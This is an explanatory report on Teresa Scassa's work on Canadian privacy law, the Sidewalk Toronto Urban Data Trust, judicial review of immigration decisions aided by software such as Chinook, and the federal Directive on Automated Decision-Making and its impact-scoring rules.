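# Teresa Scassa on public-sector automated decision-making and Canadian data governance

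## Teresa Scassa and the Canadian law of data and government decisions

Teresa Scassa is a Canadian legal scholar who holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa. She writes about privacy, the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and data governance (the rules and bodies that determine who may collect, use and share data, for what purposes and under whose oversight). Her University of Ottawa profile, *Teresa Scassa*, lists law degrees from McGill University and the University of Michigan and current projects on AI in health care, publicly accessible data and data protection reform. She and Florian Martin-Bariteau edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (2021). It includes a chapter by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso on administrative law, which governs decisions by public authorities. According to Kent (2021), in *Prof. Jennifer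 Raso publishes chapter on AI and administrative law*, Raso argued that this law did not yet account for algorithmic tools that Canadian agencies were already using. Scassa also published an article in 2021 on the federal government's rules for such tools.

She has also given evidence to parliamentary committees and advised several public bodies. The University of Windsor's *Teresa Scassa's Bio* lists a seat on the digital strategy council of Waterfront Toronto, the public agency behind the Sidewalk Toronto smart-city project, and earlier roles advising the federal Privacy Commissioner and the federal government's open-government programme. In November 2026 the University of Ottawa's *Teresa Scassa to help shape the future of global privacy* announced her appointment to the Reference Panel of the Global Privacy Assembly for 2026–2028. The panel's 15 outside experts advise the Assembly, which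 is made up of 130 privacy regulators from around the world.

### Which law covers which data

Canada has several privacy laws, and which one applies depends mostly on who holds the data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of privacy laws in Canada* gives the main divisions. The Privacy Act covers federal government institutions, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers businesses engaged in commercial activity. Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own private-sector laws, which apply instead of PIPEDA when a company's data stays inside the province. Banks, airlines and telecommunications companies fall under PIPEDA everywhere. Each province and territory also has a law for its own agencies, and provincial law generally covers municipalities, schools and hospitals.

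These laws also impose different requirements on whoever holds the information. PIPEDA "rests heavily on consent", according to *Bill C-36* (2026), an analysis by the public-interest technology law clinic CIPPIC. A federal department usually doesn't need consent to collect information, but under the Privacy Act the information must relate directly to one of its programs or activities. The Privacy Act also protects only recorded information about an identifiable person, while PIPEDA's definition covers unrecorded information too.

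Suppose a company puts sensors on a street in an Ontario city, gives the data to the city, and later sells it to a federal department. If the data identifies people, PIPEDA governs the company, Ontario's municipal privacy statute governs the city, and the Privacy Act governs the department. The parties may disagree about which law covers the initial collection, because a company under contract to a city could be collecting for the city or for itself. The federal Privacy Commissioner can investigate the company and the department, and Ontario's commissioner can investigate the city, but neither oversees all three. A resident who objects to how the data was handled must first work out who held it at the time.

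The company might also remove names and other direct identifiers before handing over any data. Someone may still be able to re-identify the people in this de-identified data. Once nobody can link the data back to a person, it generally stops being personal information, and privacy law largely doesn't apply. A government can still use it to decide which streets to police or which clinic to close. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a body called the Urban Data Trust to oversee this kind of data in Toronto.

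Enforcement against the federal government is weak even where the Privacy Act clearly applies. The Act came into force in 1983 and covers more than 250 institutions. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate them and make recommendations but cannot issue binding orders. Under the Act, a person can go to the Federal Court if a department refuses her access to her own information, but not if it collected too much information about her or shared it improperly.

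The Secretariat of the Treasury Board, the federal cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments, is reviewing the Act. One of its proposals would let the Commissioner require an institution to write and publish a corrective action plan. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) objected in August that the institution would still choose the measures and the deadline, which "would risk replacing one non-binding mechanism with another". That objection looks right on the proposal as drafted, since requiring a plan is much weaker than ordering the institution to fix the problem. The Government of Canada (2026) expects to report on the review in the winter of 2026–27. For the private sector, Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and create a regulator that can issue orders.

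### Fairness, reasons and judicial review

Privacy law governs the information officials use, but a separate body of law governs the decisions they make with it. An administrative decision is a public body's decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. Canadian judges have long held that the person affected is owed procedural fairness, which means notice, a hearing suited to the case and an unbiased decision-maker. The hearing can be as little as a chance to send in documents.

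In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada explained how much fairness a person can expect in a government decision. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen who had lived in Canada for years without status and had four children there, asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and an immigration officer refused. The Court held that the procedure owed depends on the context, including how much the decision matters to the person, and that some decisions require written reasons. It accepted an officer's notes as the reasons in Baker's case. The emphasis in those notes on her children and psychiatric illness suggested bias, and the Court set the refusal aside.

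*Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body decided lawfully, fairly and reasonably. An official had cancelled the citizenship of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally ask whether a decision was reasonable rather than substitute their own. Judges start from the official's reasons and ask whether these justify the result, given the facts and the law. Vavilov won because the official's reasons did not address important legal arguments against the cancellation.

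So a great deal depends on what the official wrote down. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that in *Bista v. Canada* (2026), the Federal Court sent back a study permit refusal because the government's lawyers could not supply reasoning that the visa officer had left out.

The rules that officials follow have different legal weight. Parliament passes statutes. The cabinet or a minister makes regulations under powers granted by statute, and these regulations bind people as law. For example, in the *Privacy Act Extension Order, No. 3* (2021), the cabinet used a power in the Privacy Act to extend the right of access to personal information to people outside Canada. Soft law consists of policies and guidelines that steer officials but that the public has no direct right to enforce.

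The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has set rules for federal departments since April 2019, belongs in this last group. It covers automated decision systems, meaning software, with or without AI, that makes an administrative decision or supports the person who makes it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) describes the Directive's rules as mandatory but also states that it "is not law". Paul Daly, an administrative law scholar, calls it non-binding in Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023). Both descriptions make sense because a department answers to the Treasury Board for following the Directive but owes no matching legal duty to the person whose application it handles.

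Soft law can still matter in court. In *Baker* the judges used the immigration department's own guidelines to help decide whether the officer had acted reasonably. An applicant can make the same kind of argument today, but the judge decides how much the guideline counts.

### A refused visa

If a woman in Nairobi applies for a visitor visa to attend her brother's wedding in Calgary, her application goes to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, describes three models that sort visitor visa applications from abroad: one for China, one for India and, since January 2022, one for everywhere else. Each model uses both rules that officers wrote and patterns that software found in past data.

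The model first identifies routine files. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. The model can approve their eligibility, meaning that they meet the conditions for the visa. An officer then checks admissibility, including any criminal or security grounds for exclusion, and makes the final decision. The Nairobi applicant has never been to Canada, so suppose the model does not approve her eligibility. It sorts her file by complexity and sends it to an officer, who doubts that she would go home after the wedding and refuses the visa.

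IRCC says that none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. That may be accurate, but it doesn't tell an applicant that the model helped determine how closely an officer looked at her file, which she would want to know. Daly suggests in his Administrative Law Matters post that officers who receive only the harder files may come to expect problems in them, though he offers no data showing that this happens. In response to the general concern, IRCC says it trains officers that the lack of automatic approval is not a reason to refuse a file.

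The applicant's first source of information is her refusal letter. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, most people refused temporary visas since July 2025 have received the officer's decision note with the letter, although the department may remove sensitive parts. The note should give the officer's reasons for not being satisfied, but it doesn't have to include how the model sorted her file.

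She can also ask for the personal information that IRCC holds about her. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Foreign nationals now have right to access personal information under Privacy Act* (2022) explains that people abroad gained this right in July 2022, along with the right to request corrections and to complain to the Commissioner. She might discover from her file that a wrong date or a missing document hurt her application, but correcting the file does not reverse the refusal.

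She can look up the software itself in public records. The Directive requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire that rates the risk of an automated decision system. The resulting impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high), determines the safeguards required. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) puts the overseas visitor visa model at level II. Anyone can download the assessment, but it describes the system in general and contains nothing about her.

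The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants to close part of this gap. Its review paper proposes a legal right to learn, on request, how an automated decision system supported a decision and what personal data it used. A person who believed the system had made a mistake could then ask for a human review. Here a human has already refused her, so the explanation would probably help her more than the review.

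The refused applicant may apply to the Federal Court if it grants her permission, called leave. Under the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), she has 60 days from learning of the refusal to apply for leave because the matter arose outside Canada. The limit is 15 days for matters arising inside Canada. A judge usually decides whether to grant leave from the written documents alone, and she cannot appeal if leave is denied. IRCC advises applicants to state that they have not received reasons even if they have the decision note, since this lets the Court obtain the complete reasons and check for anything the department removed.

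The Federal Court's decision in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) illustrates what might follow. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a chemical engineering background, wanted to study management in Canada to run a production business. An officer refused her study permit because the officer could not see a logical progression in her plans. The officer used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays information from an applicant's file and offers ready-made refusal reasons for officers to adapt. Justice Michael Battista found that Mehrara had explained the progression in detail and that the officer had not said why the explanation failed. He set the refusal aside and sent the application to a different officer.

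She argued that the Chinook software had constrained the officer's judgment and that the Court needed the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheets it had produced. Battista rejected the first argument as speculative. He also rejected the second, holding that the missing material had no bearing on the error he had found, which was visible from her evidence and the officer's reasons alone. According to the file, no risk indicator had been flagged.

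But he warned that IRCC was deleting all the material that its processing technology generated every day, and that a court might need it in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. An applicant who has to show how software affected the decision in her case will have difficulty if the department has already deleted that material.

*Mehrara* concerned a display tool, and IRCC insists that Chinook contains no AI, so the case does not settle how a court would treat the model that sorted the Nairobi application. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) review five Federal Court judgments and find that general objections to the software fail, but applicants succeed when the officer's reasons do not deal with their evidence. Daly goes further in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on Administrative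 Law Matters, arguing that people who want to know how government software works would do better with access requests and changes to statutes than with judicial review.

Technology can sometimes be the reason a case succeeds. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), which Daly also discusses, a tribunal had stripped two women of refugee status after the government produced photo comparisons. The women argued that these probably came from facial recognition software, which misidentifies women of colour more often. The Federal Court set the decision aside, mostly because the tribunal had given inadequate reasons for not looking into this. The women could point to the photographs in evidence against them, but a visa applicant whom a model has sorted into a particular queue may have nothing comparable to point to.

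Will Tao, the immigration lawyer who supplied a 1,105-page affidavit about the technology in *Mehrara*, addresses this difficulty in his master's thesis, *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025). He argues that courts cannot properly review the fairness or reasonableness of these decisions without understanding the process behind them, and he wants procedural protections written into the immigration statute.

Even if the Nairobi applicant wins, the Court will ordinarily send her application back for a new decision, which will probably come after the wedding. The second officer may also refuse her again and give better reasons.

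In her case, IRCC runs the model, assesses its risks and decides which of its records to keep, under rules that the Treasury Board wrote and she cannot directly enforce. In the sensor example, a company and two governments have IRCC's role, and the resident has to find the right regulator before she can complain. In her work on both city data and government software, Scassa asks who sets the rules for data and automated decisions and who can enforce them.

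## Sidewalk Toronto and the governance of city data, 2017 to 2020

In March 2017, Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation that the federal, Ontario and city governments had created in 2001, invited proposals for Quayside, a 12-acre site in Toronto's port lands. It chose Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and the two signed a first agreement that October. Sidewalk Labs wanted to build sensors into the neighbourhood from the start so that software could help manage traffic, energy use and public space.

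Scassa recounts this history and draws lessons from it in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* (2020). She saw the project closely as a member of Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel, though she notes that the paper's opinions are her own. According to Beatriz Botero Arcila's *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (2025), Sidewalk Labs brought an initial proposal on privacy and data governance to the panel in October 2018.

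By then the project had many critics. Local technology firms feared that a large American company would shut them out. Others worried about surveillance, about Canadian data going to servers abroad, and about a private company planning part of a city. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned that month in a disagreement over deleting personal data close to the source. In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued Waterfront Toronto and all three governments. Most residents may not have agreed with the critics. Botero Arcila cites a 2019 poll in which about 55 percent of Torontonians supported the project and 17 percent opposed it.

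Sidewalk Labs published its master plan in June 2019. It ran to about 1,500 pages and covered 190 acres, although Waterfront Toronto had asked for only 12. Waterfront Toronto refused the larger area and demanded other changes. By 31 October Sidewalk Labs had agreed to drop its proposed data trust and its category of "urban data", and to store personal information in Canada. It cancelled the project on 7 May 2020, citing economic uncertainty early in the pandemic. Botero Arcila thinks the opposition had already made the project politically unsustainable. The data trust alone can't explain the cancellation, though, because Sidewalk Labs had given it up six months earlier.

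### The Urban Data Trust

*Digital Innovation*, the data chapter of Sidewalk Labs' master plan, defined urban data as information gathered in the city's physical environment. This included streets and parks, privately owned places open to the public such as shops and lobbies, and some private buildings, for example where a landlord measured a tenant's energy use. The definition applied whether or not the data identified anyone, and whether a company or a government collected it. Sidewalk Labs excluded what it called transaction data, which people provide themselves when they use an app or sign up for a delivery.

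Sidewalk Labs had a reasonable case for inventing the category. Privacy law largely leaves out data that identifies nobody, even when its use affects a whole neighbourhood. People walking past a camera can't give meaningful consent, and they may not see the notice until they are already in view. The company also argued that data from public streets is partly a public asset, because taxpayers paid for the streets and the data may change how the streets operate. It therefore wanted no single company to control the data and proposed one approval process for everyone in the district, including itself. It preferred to begin under a contract because new legislation would take time.

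Anyone who wanted to collect or use urban data would first complete a Responsible Data Use Assessment, based on the privacy impact assessments that governments already use. The applicant would explain the project's purpose, list its data sources and who had access, describe how it complied with privacy law, and weigh its risks against its benefits. Sidewalk Labs' draft guidelines called for a beneficial purpose, clear notice to the public and as little data as possible. They would have let companies sell personal information or use it in advertising, but only with explicit consent and under closer scrutiny.

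The Urban Data Trust would decide on each application. Sidewalk Labs stated that it was not a trust in the legal sense. It would be a non-profit body, independent of both Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto. Its five board members would be a specialist in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, and one representative each for the community, the public sector, academia and Canadian business. The board would hire a chief data officer, who would approve applications, reject them or attach conditions. The trust's contracts with data collectors would give it the power to audit them, sue them for a breach and order the removal of their sensors. The collectors' fees would cover the trust's costs.

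Collectors would have to publish any non-personal or properly de-identified data in open formats unless the trust agreed to a restriction. Sidewalk Labs gave the example of a company that had spent heavily on transmitters so that its delivery robots could locate themselves to within a few millimetres. The company might go elsewhere if it had to share this data with competitors, so the trust could let it keep the data private.

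### One traffic camera

Sidewalk Labs gave the example of cameras on traffic signals. A private company and the city's transportation department want to count pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The company's software could then hold a light for someone who needs longer to cross, or raise the price of a busy drop-off zone. People crossing the street cannot practically consent, so the data collected is urban data and the company files an assessment.

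The camera does its counting on the device and immediately deletes the raw video. The company registers the camera on a public map and sends the counts to the city's open-data portal, where a researcher could use them to study near misses at an intersection. The company keeps some de-identified information indefinitely to train its software, with access limited to key staff. The city also collects licence plate images to enforce curb rules but does not publish them. Sidewalk Labs expected the trust to approve the system because its benefits were clear and the company had reduced the risks.

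Sidewalk Labs lists as a risk how long the company would keep some images for calibration, which is hard to reconcile with a camera that deletes its raw video immediately. It also acknowledges that the personal information could reveal people's movements and schedules, and that police or parties to a lawsuit might obtain it. Because the process also applied to public bodies, the city would have needed the trust's permission for its own enforcement cameras.

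### What property law can do for data

Much of the public argument in Toronto was about who would own data like these counts. Scassa (2018), in *Data Ownership*, had already explained why property law gives only a limited answer. If the camera records forty cyclists crossing at 8 a.m., nobody owns that fact, because copyright law leaves facts in the public domain. Copyright can protect a sufficiently original compilation of counts, but this protection is "thin" and doesn't extend to the facts inside, so a competitor could count the same cyclists from the same corner. Copyright also requires a human author, as Scassa points out in Digital Journal's *Q&A*, and it isn't obvious who that would be when a machine produces the data.

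The company could keep the counts secret and rely on the law of confidential information instead. That protection is vulnerable to hackers and leaks, and it doesn't help with data the company must publish. In practice, companies control data largely by controlling the sensors and servers and by signing contracts with anyone who gets access.

Individuals have some rights over data about themselves, including a right to see it and, in Europe, a right to move it to another service. In her 2020 paper, Scassa calls "ownership" an inaccurate word for these rights. A person can hold them over a file that a company also claims to own. Stronger property rights would not necessarily help the public. As Scassa notes in her earlier paper, lawmakers would then have to balance the owner's rights against everyone else's interest in using the data.

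### Scassa's case against the trust

In the 2020 paper, Scassa compares the plan with a "knowledge commons", an idea she takes from Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg. In a knowledge commons, a community jointly governs how it shares knowledge or data. Contributors choose what data to pool and for what purpose, and help write the rules. Sidewalk Labs instead began by defining a category of data, then put everyone who collected it under a body of its own design.

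She found the category hard to define because urban data was defined by place and transaction data by a relationship between a person and a business, and much data involves both. A ride-hailing company's record of a trip is transaction data, but it also shows how someone moved through the district. Water-use data determines a household's bill, but it also measures use at a particular address. Scassa suggests that such data might start as transaction data and become urban data once aggregated, but the plan left this unclear.

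The category also covered too much. A community group would have needed approval to count park visitors with an app, though volunteers can do the same with pen and paper. An environmentalist would have needed it to measure air quality, and a garage owner would have needed it for security cameras that privacy law already regulates. Scassa sees little value in a second layer of approval for the cameras, and she objects to treating their footage as something to share at all. These examples are strong evidence against the definition because Sidewalk Labs itself chose them to show how the process would work.

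Ownership and control of the data were disputed from the start. Many people assumed the City of Toronto would control data from streets and other public places. Sidewalk Labs evidently disagreed but was slow to say so. Alyssa Harvey-Dawson, writing about data governance for the company, said nobody had a right to own information from Quayside's physical environment, yet the master plan called urban data a collective asset. Scassa points out that these claims differ, because anyone may use data in the public domain, whereas a community that owns data together can keep others out. She compares urban data to *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that treated inhabited land as belonging to nobody. Somebody had chosen to collect this data, and other people already had interests in it. Because the project went ahead before anyone had settled who controlled the data, nobody could say who was contributing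 it and so deserved a part in writing the rules.

This uncertainty was especially awkward for the public sector. Scassa explains that governments can legitimately collect personal information without consent because of the democratic process. Sidewalk Labs intended the trust to substitute for consent when private companies collected data in public places. But the trust would also have had power over an elected city council. If Toronto had decided to put a new kind of sensor on light poles across the city, the trust could have refused to allow it in the district.

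Brian Beamish, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, objected to this too, and wanted the province to modernise its privacy laws and give his office stronger powers. Scassa treats public-sector governance as a real alternative that Sidewalk Labs had rejected, but she doesn't argue that the city should take all the data. In a knowledge commons, public bodies and companies would agree on which data to share and would keep their rights in it. Ontario law was an obstacle even to that in 2019, because a public body couldn't just hand the management of its data to an outside organisation with its own rules. By the time her paper came out, the province had changed the law to allow for such organisations.

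Scassa's main lesson is that data governance should be worked out while a project is still being designed, and that everyone with a stake in the data should take part. Sidewalk Labs instead kept adding to its scheme as complaints came in. Local firms wanted to collect data in the district, so the company opened it to them. It couldn't promise that they would all protect privacy, so it required everyone to get approval. Critics also doubted that de-identification was enough, so the trust had to judge ethics as well as privacy. Scassa concludes that the trust "was designed to do too much". She also criticises the decision to give the whole community one seat in five on the board, as if its members all wanted the same thing.

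Natasha Tusikov, writing for the Centre for Free Expression (2019), objected that a vendor was setting the terms that would govern its own business. That is a fair complaint, but in its request for proposals, which Botero Arcila quotes, Waterfront Toronto had asked the winning company to help create legal frameworks for privacy and data sharing.

Scassa makes a strong case about what went wrong in Toronto, but she does not show that a shared design process, which remains untested there, would have succeeded. Residents, start-ups, three governments and Alphabet wanted different things and might have talked for years without agreeing. Botero Arcila, writing five years later, knew of no data intermediary that had worked in a place where data is collected constantly, such as a city.

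### Open data, privacy law and the city

Lisa Austin, who holds a chair in law and technology at the University of Toronto, and the computer engineer David Lie examined the trust's failure in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments* (2021). In *Designing data trusts*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *CBA National*, Austin calls the model "incoherent" because it never reconciled open access to data with the need to review how people collect and use it.

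In the traffic camera example, the trust would review the company before it counted anyone, but once the counts were on the open-data portal, an insurer or a property developer could download them. Scassa reads the plan as requiring permission only for data that was not already open, so the trust would never have reviewed the insurer's use of the counts, and reviewing every download would have meant the data was hardly open.

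The trust would also have been outside much of the law that holds public bodies to account. Beamish warned that data protection and transparency laws would not apply to it. Scassa adds that it was unlikely to have any special enforcement powers, because no statute would have created it.

Botero Arcila goes further and calls the trust incompatible with Canadian data protection law, relying largely on Beamish's analysis. Canadian law has no category of urban data, and a private agreement can't override the rules on personal information. A company would still have needed meaningful consent under PIPEDA, or a basis in law if Ontario's municipal privacy statute applied. The trust's approval would have supplied neither. A company might have taken that approval as proof that its project was legal, and the Commissioner might later have found that it wasn't.

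This is convincing for personal information but less so for other data. Sidewalk Labs wrote that existing privacy laws would still apply and that the trust's approval was not a ruling on legality. A contract about air quality readings wouldn't conflict with privacy law. The traffic camera is a harder case because it films identifiable people before it counts them. If that counts as collecting personal information, deleting the video a moment later doesn't remove the need for consent or legal authority.

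Botero Arcila blames the institutions behind the project more than Scassa does. Waterfront Toronto was at arm's length from the governments that created it, and freedom of information laws did not cover it. City planners offered preliminary comments, but the city's formal approval would have come only near the end. In her view, this let the mayor support the project without taking much responsibility for it. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association had argued that Waterfront Toronto had no power to make data policy, but the association dropped its lawsuit after the project was cancelled, so no court decided the point.

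Scassa still sees a use for data trusts. She wants legislation that recognises them and lets cities create trusts with the power to decide which uses of data from public spaces are acceptable. Such a trust would avoid two of the Toronto proposal's main weaknesses because it would have legal authority and an elected council behind it. It would still have to reconcile open data with reviewing how the data is used.

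### After the cancellation

As Scassa points out, dropping the trust left companies and public bodies to manage their own data under existing law. The problem of data that privacy law doesn't cover remained unsolved. The City of Toronto had begun work on a Digital Infrastructure Plan, a general framework for smart-city projects, but according to Botero Arcila it was not due until late 2021. If Sidewalk Labs had stayed, the city would have had to judge the company's master plan before finishing its own rules.

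The dispute also bears on open data, which governments publish in reusable formats under licences that let others use it. Scassa co-edited a book on the subject, *The Future of Open Data*. Her chapter, *Open Government Data and Confidential Commercial Information*, describes governments increasingly contracting with companies for technology that collects, processes and analyses data. A city that once counted its own traffic might now buy the counts from a company. If the company can treat them as confidential commercial information, the city may be unable to publish them, much as the delivery-robot company could have kept its data private under Sidewalk Labs' plan. A city can avoid this by making sure, before it signs, that the contract requires publication.

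## The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, 2019 to 2026

A federal department that buys decision software can have the same problem as a city that buys traffic counts, because the supplier may not want anyone to examine the product. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department using proprietary software to secure, in the purchase contract, the government's right to test the software when needed for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outside parties audit it.

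The Treasury Board has revised the Directive several times since it took effect in April 2019. The latest changes followed a fourth review, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat ran a survey from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025, according to its *Consultations on the 4th Review*. By October 2025 the Secretariat was citing the amended text in its instructions to departments.

### Which systems and departments it covers

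According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers a system that replaces or assists human judgment at any stage of an administrative decision, if the department developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020 or has significantly modified it since. The system must also be in use on real clients, which includes pilots but not laboratory tests.

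The guide's examples of covered systems include software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, writes a summary for an officer deciding eligibility, or screens résumés for a government job. The Directive does not cover a program that enforces a minimum age of 18 set by regulation, since applying the rule takes no judgment.

IRCC insists that Chinook contains no AI, but the Directive can apply to any software that brings together information for an officer. Chinook's age matters more in determining whether it is covered. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates Chinook's use to 2018, before the Directive's cut-off of April 2020, so the rules would apply only if IRCC has significantly modified it since then.

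The Directive does not cover some large institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. The Directive also does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces, although it does cover the Department of National Defence. It does not bind national security systems, but the Secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the Directive's rules as they can without harming security. The 2023 text also exempted agents of Parliament such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

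The directive also doesn't cover systems that inform policy. If a model helped a department choose which regional office to close, the department would not have to assess the model, even though the closure would affect everyone who used the office. Privacy law has a similar gap for city data that doesn't identify anyone.

### From the first assessment to the refusal letter

The assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme is normally responsible for following the Directive. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final version on the government's open-data portal. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the system, monitor the results, and update the assessment if the system's functions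 or scope change.

The impact level determines most of the other safeguards. The safeguards in the table appear in both the 2023 text and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft used in the fourth review.

| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | No higher approval |
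| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | No higher approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

The experts can be academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations or paid consultants, but they can also work for the government. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live.

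The department must also tell people that an automated system will make or help make the decision. The 2023 text required this notice at level II and above, and the 2024 draft extended it to level I. Under the draft, the department would publish a general explanation of every system. At level II and above, anyone refused a benefit or service would also get an individual explanation of the main factors behind the system's output and how officers had used it.

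The Directive adds little on recourse. Departments must give clients the options that already exist for challenging a decision, which for a refused visitor visa mainly means asking the Federal Court for leave. Departments must also publish information on how well the system is meeting the programme's objectives.

### How the score works

The assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. Questions about data carry 55 points and questions about the system's impact carry 52, together nearly two-thirds of the risk points. The other risk questions concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions cover consultations, data quality, privacy, audit trails and similar measures.

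The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which means 60 or more, the tool reduces the raw score by 15 percent. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

Suppose a department's system for helping decide disability benefit claims scores 92 risk points, which is 54.4 percent of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the department has 60 mitigation points, the system's score is reduced by 15 percent to 78.2, or 46.3 percent of the maximum, and the system moves down to level II. With 59 mitigation points, the system would get no reduction and stay at level III.

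Level III would have required a human to make the final decision on each claim and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, to approve the launch. Neither rule applies at level II. Under the 2023 text, the department would also no longer have to give staff training courses or publish the fuller system description required at level III, but it would still need one peer reviewer.

This trade is questionable because consultations and audit trails, though useful, don't replace a person who reads the claim before the department refuses it. However, the reduction changes the level only for systems that score a little above a threshold. It can bring a system down from level III only if the raw score is below about 59 percent, and a system with the maximum risk score would still be at level IV.

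The department also fills in the questionnaire itself. The Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But a department that can't answer the risk questions about its own system could end up with a lower impact level and fewer safeguards.

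### What the Directive adds to administrative law

Scassa's UBC Law Review article, *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021), critically examines the Directive and its relationship to administrative law. A court applying the duty of procedural fairness usually looks at one person's case after the decision, while the Directive requires a department to examine the whole system before it affects anyone. A visitor visa applicant could hardly demand a bias test of the model or a peer review of its design, but the Directive requires both at level II.

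If IRCC published a poor assessment, she couldn't sue for a better one, because the Directive is soft law. At most she could cite the failure when challenging her own refusal, as with the guidelines in *Baker*.

Enforcement inside government is weak too. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act, the statute on how the government manages its money and departments. But during the fourth review the Secretariat acknowledged that the government's Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for the guidance and the questionnaire, has no power to monitor compliance. Deputy heads monitor compliance in their own departments, and they also answer for the results of the systems used there.

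The government's case for a directive is that the rules have to keep up with fast-changing technology. The preamble commits the government to revising the Directive as technology changes, and the Treasury Board can do this without a bill. The 2023 changes, for example, took effect on 25 April, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). Departments had six months to make new systems comply and a year for existing ones. Parliament's AI bill, AIDA, would not have covered federal departments and never passed.

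This is a good reason to keep a 106-question form out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out the right to an explanation or to a human review, which wouldn't need rewriting every time the software changed. Parliament could legislate those rights and leave the questionnaire to the Treasury Board. The directive itself is also reviewed less often now. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months, and the 2023 amendments changed this to every two years.

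### What the reviews changed

The third review produced the 2023 amendments, which partly addressed the complaint about scope by extending the Directive to decisions about federal employees, including hiring, performance management and security screening. Departments now had to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, when critics might still have some influence. The amendments also strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanations, but did not give the public a right to enforce any of these changes.

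In the fourth review, the Secretariat addressed compliance more directly, proposing that each department submit a signed report confirming that it had followed the Directive and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's account of the consultation, *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), reports that the Secretariat rejected both ideas. There was general agreement that accountability needed strengthening, but some respondents had said that publishing a summary would not improve compliance. The Secretariat chose instead to update the reporting rules and write more guidance.

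Respondents also asked for an independent regulator or oversight body. The Secretariat left the idea for a later, broader policy update. It also put off a duty to consult affected people before using a system, independent review of systems, wider coverage of organisations and tools, and a reassessment of the scoring. These deferred proposals cover much of what critics wanted. Of the 50 institutions that commented, 29 were federal and only eight were from civil society, so the departments that would have to do the extra work were well represented.

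The fourth review strengthened some protections. The Secretariat added a requirement on human rights and expanded training for levels III and IV to cover privacy, equity and human rights. It also added questions to the assessment about consulting the people a system affects and about bias in training data, and gave space for written answers to some questions. Most respondents wanted the Directive to apply to agents of Parliament, but others said the agents needed an exemption to protect their independence. The Secretariat kept exemptions and made their wording clearer. A list of unacceptable uses of AI, based on the European Union's AI Act, was still being prepared.

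One proposed change is relevant to the deleted records that worried Justice Battista in *Mehrara*. The 2023 text required departments to document the decisions of automated decision systems. The 2024 draft changed this to "decisions and assessments", which is a much better fit for a model that sorts applications for an officer. Under the 2023 wording, a department could say that such a model made no decisions, so there was nothing to record.

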